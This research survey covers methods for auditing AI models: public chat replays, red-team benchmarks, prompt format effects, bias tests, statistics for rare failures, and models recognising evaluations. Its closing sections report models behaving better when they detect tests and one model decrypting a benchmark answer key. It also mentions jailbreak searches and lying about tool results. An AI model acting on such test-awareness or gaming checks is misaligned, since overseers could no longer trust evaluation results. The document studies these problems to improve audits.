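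Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the WildChat rates were within a factor of 11 of the rates in real use. That margin is wide, but the rates vary across categories by four orders of magnitude, so an auditor can still tell the common problems from the rare ones. Old conversations can also reveal new faults, as when GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as in real use.

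WildChat was much less useful for six categories involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results. The raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The average error across all eight misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6, so part of this gap may arise because raw ratios become extreme when a behaviour is very rare in one of the two samples. A large gap is still to be expected, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

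Outsiders also cannot see a model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's graders normally read. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader who sees only a confident answer has little evidence that the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

### WildChat and Petri rank models alike

To compare companies, Sheahan and Carroll then sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking mark every answer it considered misaligned in any way. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) includes a chart of results for eleven of these models from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. In a Petri audit, one language model invents a scenario and plays the other parts over many turns, trying to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct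 in the model being tested. A second model then scores the result.

The two methods use very different probes, yet they put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.973). Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations, in which case an auditor could learn something about grave risks from cheap, ordinary prompts. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, which its scenarios provoke along with the serious ones. If so, a good Petri score is weaker evidence about grave risks than its users may think. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to rank the models by Petri's most serious findings alone.

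Model age could also explain much of the agreement. Newer models generally did better on both measures, and any two tests on which models improve over time will rank them similarly. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of unlabelled models in Leike's chart from their release dates, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The order barely changed when they used OpenAI's o3 as the judge, but both judges could share that bias.

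### The case for adversarial prompts

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how much two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from ordinary use. She compared them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats, using one measure of similarity based on the prompts' words and another based on their meaning, as represented by a neural network.

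| | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts are thus more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because prompts on one theme will resemble one another more than they resemble a mixture of recipes, homework and computer code. Kaur also stresses that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents only ordinary use. AdvBench could be unlike ordinary queries and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intended. Nobody outside the companies can check this without a large public collection of real attacks, and she knows of none. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

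People defend adversarial prompts as a test of how a model holds up under attack, not as a sample of average use. An attacker looks for whatever works and repeats it, so a model's average behaviour with ordinary users is a poor guide to how it will respond to one. OpenAI tests its models with attackers that probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation, and it reports the model's worst-case performance. For GPT-5.6 it also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI considers traditional tests better than replay for severe harms that are too rare for replay to catch.

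Difficult prompts also help developers measure progress. OpenAI introduced its challenging prompts because models had nearly perfect scores on the older tests, which could no longer show much improvement. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, makes a similar argument for Petri. In an article from the think tank AEI, he calls it the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that developers can try to improve step by step, though he adds that it is imperfect. Developers may improve the score faster than the behaviour, so a check based on real conversations is also useful.

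### The form of the question

Prompts about the same topic can also give different results because of their form. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that many researchers had used to measure the politics of language models. It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The models tested are now old, but the experiment separates several effects that auditors still have to deal with.

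Ten models first received the four options without being required to choose one. Four never chose, and even the most compliant model made no choice for about a quarter of the statements. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose, so they had measured positions that the models would not normally take.

The exact wording mattered too. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 (further left) and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4 (more libertarian). This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own website in 2020.

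Finally, the researchers asked for free text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 usually agreed in the multiple-choice version but disagreed in the free text. A model from Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This suggests that the format itself pushes models towards one kind of answer, whatever the topic. Röttger and colleagues advise auditors to test models in the form in which people use them, vary the wording and limit their conclusions to the setting they tested.

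*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends multiple-choice tests. It collected millions of answers to the same questionnaire, which would have been impractical with free text, and cites earlier evidence that different questionnaires place models on the same side. Röttger and colleagues' own results partly support this, since both models they tested with reworded questions stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout. Multiple-choice tests may therefore be more reliable for showing which side a model is on than how far it leans.

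However, questionnaires could agree for another reason. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) also found that all six models it tested leaned left on all three of its questionnaires. It argues that such audits partly measure how a model adapts to the kind of person who seems to be asking. If every questionnaire seems to come from the same sort of researcher, the results can agree without applying to other users.

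*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared matched multiple-choice and free-text answers, which had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale 70.6% of the time. Changes in terminology had a larger effect on multiple-choice answers for nine of ten models, while changes in a question's premise had a larger effect on free text for eight of ten. An auditor therefore cannot assume that results that stay the same after rewording in one format will do so in the other. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages, found that the language also affected their political scores, and concluded that running a questionnaire once is not enough.

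Auditors can also build large tests from the kinds of prompts people really use. *IssueBench* (2025) takes 3,916 writing-request templates and 212 political issues from real conversations, words each issue in three ways, and combines every template with every wording to produce 2,490,576 prompts. The parts of this full factorial design are realistic, but its overall average would still need reweighting to describe real use.

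Personality tests have similar problems. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with the answers they were likely to give to everyday queries. The questionnaires' wording makes it obvious which trait they measure, and the models gave socially desirable answers. When a model was told to play a person of a certain age or sex, its questionnaire scores changed much as real people's scores vary with age and sex, but its everyday answers did not follow that pattern. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models' descriptions of their own traits rarely predicted what they did in tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that the link exists but is selective. It notes that most earlier work relied on very broad traits, and also tests narrower questions about a specific behaviour.

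### Bias in trick questions and realistic tasks

The same problem affects the choice of a model. Suppose a publisher wants the model with the least gender bias for writing children's stories, and picks the one with the best score on a standard bias test. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether this would work. They call the standard tests "trick tests". In one, the model reads a sentence about a physician and a secretary and must say which of them "he" or "she" refers to. Another measures whether a male or a female word is more likely to follow the name of an occupation.

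For comparison, they had seven models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and short texts for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. They counted the pronouns to see how often the person was male ($p^m$) or female ($p^f$), and calculated several measures of bias. Two of them were

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{o}(p_o^m - p_o^f), \qquad \text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{o}|p_o^m - p_o^f|$$

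where *o* is an occupation. A model that makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman can have a skew of 0, because the two tendencies cancel out, while its neutrality score is 1, the worst possible. The third measure was how closely the results followed stereotypes.

Among the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three trick tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures for each of three tasks), while a size picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a publisher could not choose a model for bedtime stories based on its bias in language exercises. The study is small, and the researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves rather than taking them from users.

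Realistic prompts can make a model look worse by exposing bias that simpler prompts miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied models that decide which job applicants to interview. Earlier tests with simpler prompts had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between races and between men and women.

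### Who holds the conversations

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from recent private conversations, which only the developers have. Outside auditors can ask a developer to replay them, but then the developer chooses the conversations, generates the answers and reports the results. Publicly registering a forecast stops the developer from changing it later, but outsiders still cannot check the real rate the developer announces. Auditors face the same problem when a company supplies the data for a fairness audit.

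Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers compare public sets of conversations with their private traffic and publish the size of the errors. An outsider who finds a behaviour in 30 of 100,000 WildChat answers could then use the average error, a factor of 2.44, to roughly estimate that the real rate is between 12 and 73 per 100,000. The true rate could well lie outside that range, because 2.44 is only an average. The figure also comes from a comparison with ChatGPT, and WildChat consists of older ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues do not know whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, and only those companies have the traffic needed to find out.

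## Rare failures that ordinary sampling misses

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 100,000 prompts drawn from real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, she would still get this result 37% of the time. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail 10,000 times daily. Developers who replay real conversations face the same limit, since they would have to replay many millions to see a failure that occurs once in many millions.

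### What a clean result is worth

A clean result does set an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual 95% limit is the rate *p* at which *n* independent probes would all pass just 5% of the time. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, solves for it by taking logarithms:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

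By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean probes is about 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The limit is 1% after 300 clean probes and 3 in 100,000 after 100,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, provided they had seen more than 30 patients. The limit applies only to the distribution that the probes came from. An auditor who sends 520 attack prompts and sees no harmful answers can put the failure rate on such prompts below about 0.57%, but this doesn't give her a limit for ordinary use.

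The rule bounds the failure rate, not the number of failures in the next batch of probes. If the true rate is at that bound after 100,000 clean probes, the next 100,000 will contain three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, put the confidence that the next batch will contain at most three failures at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a limit of four instead.

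The limit can be far too pessimistic if the auditor already knows something about the system. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye, although nothing suggests the new one is worse. If a doctor starts by assuming the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, the same 167 patients give a 95% limit of 0.11%. An auditor of a slightly updated model could reason the same way, but anyone who doubts that the update was slight would reject the auditor's starting assumption.

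Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable harm rate $p_1$ and an acceptable one $p_0$. After *n* clean prompts, the odds that the rate is unacceptable change by the factor

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable one is half that. Testing 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and finding no failures multiplies the odds of the worse rate by 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to 44%. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 458 prompts without a failure reduce the odds tenfold, and the probability falls from 50% to 9%. A benchmark of a few hundred prompts can therefore provide good evidence about common harms but very little evidence about rare ones.

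The stakes determine how much evidence is enough. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should require evidence that reduces those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100, but about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

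Finding one harmful answer in 520 can be evidence for or against a higher failure rate. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the finding raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. If the rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, it lowers the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold, because that rate would be expected to produce about five harmful answers.

All these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many variants of the same request. If 520 prompts come in families of ten, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Published results often omit the details readers need to correct for this. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports problems on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, but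 the card does not give the number of bad answers, so readers cannot work out how often a user would get one.

### When a red-team exercise is informative

In a red-team exercise, testers try to make a system fail. Kaur points out that the result is informative only if they succeed more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones. Suppose they succeed with probability $q_1$ on an unsafe system and $q_0$ on a safe one. If they succeed, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by $q_1/q_0$. If they don't, the odds are multiplied by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$.

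| Success on unsafe systems | Success on safe systems | Effect of a success on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Multiplies them by 9 | Divides them by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Multiplies them by 1.06 | Divides them by 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | None | None |

An exercise might succeed on safe systems because its grader counts harmless answers as harmful, or because the testers accept information that any model would give. The rates in the table are illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate is weak evidence by itself. When testers with the rates in the first row fail to break a system, that result is as strong as the evidence from about 4,400 clean prompts when comparing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000.

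If a tester sends a hundred prompts and bases each on the previous answer, the auditor has to count the whole exercise as one trial. For a second trial, the tester would have to start again without using what she learned, or someone else would have to run the exercise.

Testers can measure $q_1$ by trying their procedure on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The measurement will be too favourable if the audited model, unlike the known one, behaves better when it recognises a test. The rate on safe systems is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that a system is safe.

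### Sampling where failures are likely

An auditor who knows roughly where failures occur can send most of her probes there and correct for it afterwards. Suppose that all of a chatbot's failures involve one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 10,000 real prompts, and that the chatbot fails on 10% of them. The overall failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.10 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

An auditor who samples 100,000 ordinary prompts sees one failure on average. If she instead samples 1,000 prompts of the risky kind, she sees about 100 failures, and her estimate of their 10% failure rate has a standard error of 0.95 points. She multiplies that rate by the known share of risky prompts among ordinary ones, 1 in 10,000, and gets an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000, give or take about 10%. She would need about 11 million ordinary prompts to be as precise.

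The calculation depends on the share of real traffic that risky prompts make up. If it is 1 in 5,000, the true rate is twice her estimate, and more probes of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Someone with access to real traffic can measure the share by sorting prompts, without querying the system. If the share is 1 in 10,000, a random sample of a million prompts would contain about 100 risky ones, enough to estimate the share to within about 10%. An outsider without such records has to guess the share.

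The 1,000 probes also reveal nothing about failures outside the risky group. If the chatbot fails on 1 in 50,000 of those other prompts, the overall rate is three times her estimate. By the rule of three, she would need to test 300,000 prompts from outside the group, with no failures, to show that the rate there is below 1 in 100,000. Oversampling can therefore measure a known problem with few probes, but ruling out unknown ones still requires a great many ordinary probes.

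*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of oversampling that Pinterest uses every day to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to its views times a risk score from another model, plus a small constant. The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection, so the overlap condition holds and importance weights can remove the bias.

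A language model then labels the selected items, and its mistakes matter more as violations get rarer. If θ is the true rate, *r* the share of violations that the labeller recognises and *f* the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

When 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. With ordinary prompts, the same labeller would make the chatbot auditor's estimated failure rate about 100 times too high, because false alarms would far outnumber real failures. With the risky prompts, where 10% of answers are failures, it would inflate her estimate by only about 1%.

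An algorithm can search for failures when nobody knows where they are. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. On one juggling problem, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method starts with equal probabilities for all the values, then raises the probability of those that appear in failed questions, and repeats this ten times. It finally mixes the learned distribution with the original one to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme.

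In the best case, on a problem given to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 1/156 as many questions as uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. In that test, the model's answer was the majority choice among 16 attempts. With four attempts, the advantage almost disappeared on the same problem because more of the errors were random and did not depend on the numbers in the question. The method also revealed differences that ordinary accuracy scores would hide, such as error rates on another problem of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for a mathematics model from the Qwen family.

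A search for inputs that produce rare outputs can fail without warning. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling estimated very small probabilities better than random sampling in small language models. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, a search often finds no input that produces them, so the estimate is zero.

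### Rare answers to ordinary prompts

A failure can also be rare because a model seldom gives a particular answer, even to a prompt that can elicit it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small open models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round their safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

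Some of this rise could come from errors by the automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge usually errs less often than that, though its error rate may differ between models.

The wording of a request can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. An auditor who tests one wording many times may therefore learn less than one who spreads the same number of queries over many wordings.

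Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then used importance weights to correct for the change. This method requires access to the model's weights, so a black-box auditor has to sample the original model repeatedly.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

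In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer will show the behaviour of interest. Even if every test answer is harmless, some prompts are more likely than others to produce a harmful one, and the highest probabilities indicate what a larger set of prompts might elicit.

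They turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests that the score exceeded by only one prompt in *n* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*:

$$\psi(n) = \alpha + \beta \ln n, \qquad p(n) = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi(n)}\right)$$

They estimate α and β from the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line to larger values of *n*. The table shows a simplified example with a line through only two measured points.

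| One prompt in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Small errors grow as the line gets longer. If the second measurement had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last forecast would be 50 times lower, at about 1 in 3,000.

The developer can use the forecast to estimate several kinds of risk. One is the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts that users will send. Another is the share of prompts above some threshold, such as 50%. A third is the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* prompts gets one answer:

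$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The probability of at least one failure can be large even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If a million prompts each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely each prompt was to make several older Claude models produce a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests of various sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe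 the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer could not safely rely on any single forecast.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were more accurate when predicting the share of prompts above a threshold, with an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude.

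Measuring the probability of a fixed sentence takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities and misses harmful answers that are worded differently. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that a black-box auditor could copy. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a key term. Three quarters of the time, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But sampling gives imprecise estimates of smaller probabilities. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in 1,000 answers will show nothing in 100 answers about 90% of the time.

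All the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption would fail if attackers learned from the model's answers or users found new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the line by six orders of magnitude, and no experiment has shown that it stays straight that far.

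### RARETRAP

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach rare failures in stages instead of extrapolating to them. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and answers from the audited model. It uses a second language model to build the prompts. They call this model a surrogate, but it does not imitate the audited model, so "builder" is clearer here. The method works as follows:

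1. Draw 200 numbers from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Use a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where the builder represents its tokens. Replace each point with the nearest token and join the tokens into a prompt.
3. Send 1,000 such prompts and score the severity of each answer, for example by its length.
4. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe answers. Make small random changes to their underlying numbers to produce 900 more, accepting only changes that keep the answer above the severity of the mildest of the 100.
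5. Repeat step 4 until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity.

Each stage covers a tenth of the probability of the one before. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events and $F_m$ is the target, then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens. The thresholds for the first three stages were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the prompts in the final set reached 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one answer that long.

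All 12 models tested, ten with open weights plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes wrote extremely long answers, and the ten open models also got stuck repeating themselves. With the same small Qwen model as the builder, the open models' estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the limit on every prompt tried. The rate was about 0.03% for Claude and 1.3% for GPT-5.4, but these two figures are not directly comparable because GPT-5.4 used a higher reasoning setting.

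Changing the builder changes the prompt distribution, which can greatly change the estimates. The table gives each model's estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens when it served as its own builder and when the small Qwen model did.

| Audited model | Itself as builder | Qwen3-0.6B as builder |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
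| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The largest change is a factor of 59. Using one builder for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on the choice of builder. When Qwen3-0.6B was the builder, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar chances of severe repetition, 5.7% and 5.0%. When the builder was a different small Qwen model, the chances were 0.61% and 0.09%, so Nemotron appeared about seven times as likely to fail.

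Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because real users do not choose words by their position in a model's token space. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with its safety filter. In four tests, the average estimate over five runs agreed with direct random sampling, but Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those tests covered. The method could give more useful rates if someone found a way to draw its prompts from a distribution close to real use.

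### Producing a failure and measuring its rate

Showing that a system can fail in some way takes much less evidence than showing how often it does. Suppose a search reports a harmful answer, and there is only a 1% chance that it would report one by mistake if the system could not produce it. By Kaur's reasoning, the finding makes the odds that the system can produce the answer 100 times higher. It gives almost no information about the rate in real use, because the search may have found a prompt that no user would ever send. Jones and colleagues make the same point about methods that optimise prompts, and add that these methods can also miss failures that users will encounter.

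A sample of real prompts with no failures can show that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, but it cannot show that the system is incapable of the behaviour. A developer deciding whether to fix a dangerous fault may need only evidence that the system can produce it, while one predicting how many users it will affect needs to know how often it occurs in real use.

The failure rate in real use can also change after someone demonstrates a failure. Suppose testers find a prompt that causes a failure half the time. Nobody else has sent it, so it adds nothing to that rate. If the prompt then spreads online and makes up 1 in 100,000 of a billion daily prompts, it will cause 5,000 failures a day, even though the model has not changed.

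## Systems that can tell probes from real use

If a chatbot passes a million test prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 3 in a million. If the chatbot behaves differently in tests than in real use, this result does not apply to real use, and testing another million prompts would not change that.

Suppose a system treats a share $r_Q$ of the probes and a share $r_P$ of real inputs as tests. It fails at a rate *g* on inputs it treats as tests and at a rate *b* on all others. If nothing else affects the failure rate, the audit misses the true rate by

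$$\theta_P - \theta_Q = (r_Q - r_P)(b - g)$$

The first factor measures how well the system distinguishes probes from real inputs, and the second measures how much its behaviour depends on that distinction. The audit is misleading only if both factors are nonzero.

A system can behave differently on probes than in real use without anyone intending it. A language model may answer more carefully when a prompt looks like an exam question. A loan model whose training data included no 19-year-old with thirty years' work experience may give an arbitrary answer to a probe that describes one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on very little snow but whose owner drives in snow almost every day.

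Companies can also deliberately treat auditors differently from ordinary users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) says that regulators usually announce their audits, or the company can easily spot them. It cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta removed scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find, instead of filtering them out everywhere.

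### How recognisable tests are

Williams and colleagues measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to provoke scheming or cheating. GPT-5.2 produced all the answers, and the researchers then applied three measures.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
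| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is being tested (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how someone will check or grade its work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or doing homework.

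Replayed conversations, which OpenAI also uses to forecast misbehaviour, came within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate on all three measures. Suppose a model acted on the detector's labels, failing on 1% of inputs labelled as real use and on none labelled as tests. Its failure rate in real use would be 0.95%. A traditional test would measure a rate of 0.011% or less, while a replay would measure one between 0.86% and 0.98%.

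The first measure describes an ability to recognize tests, because the researchers showed the detector the whole conversation and asked it directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether something is a test does not reveal whether it noticed while answering the original prompt. The other two measures come closer to revealing this, but they miss any recognition that the model does not put into words.

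Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the internal signal of this recognition grows predictably with size. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a simple detector from the internal activity of six open models. At the layer where it worked best, the detector ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real one more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the test prompts came from a benchmark and the real ones from WildChat, so the detector may partly have picked up differences in style or topic.

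The internal signal was only weakly correlated with the awareness that models stated in their answers. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models and was mostly no higher than for a random direction in the model's activity. Stated awareness is also hard to measure. On a four-point scale, a judge model found signs of it in about 3% to 6% of answers from fully trained Olmo models. When the researchers had the same answers rescored from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% scored above zero. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare.

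Making a scenario more realistic may not be enough to hide a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, published at ICML 2026, reports that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their situation eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

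Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still answer as it would have anyway, but in a few cases recognition clearly changes what it does. Heidari and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find answers through ordinary searches, worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on 2 of 1,266 problems and tried on 16 others.

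Results from safety tests are less consistent. Heidari and colleagues review three studies that inserted or removed statements about testing in a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts. That result comes from one model and one set of prompts, so it may not hold more widely. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only limited effects in open reasoning models.

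Mentions of being tested are also becoming more common in model outputs. Bharadwaj compares two versions of Olmo that differ only in how long their reinforcement learning lasted. According to Heidari and colleagues, the extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being tested. If those statements do affect behaviour, a newer model could score better on a safety test without being any safer in use.

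Other researchers alter a model's internal activity. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the tests, but the suppressed features may also affect behaviour directly.

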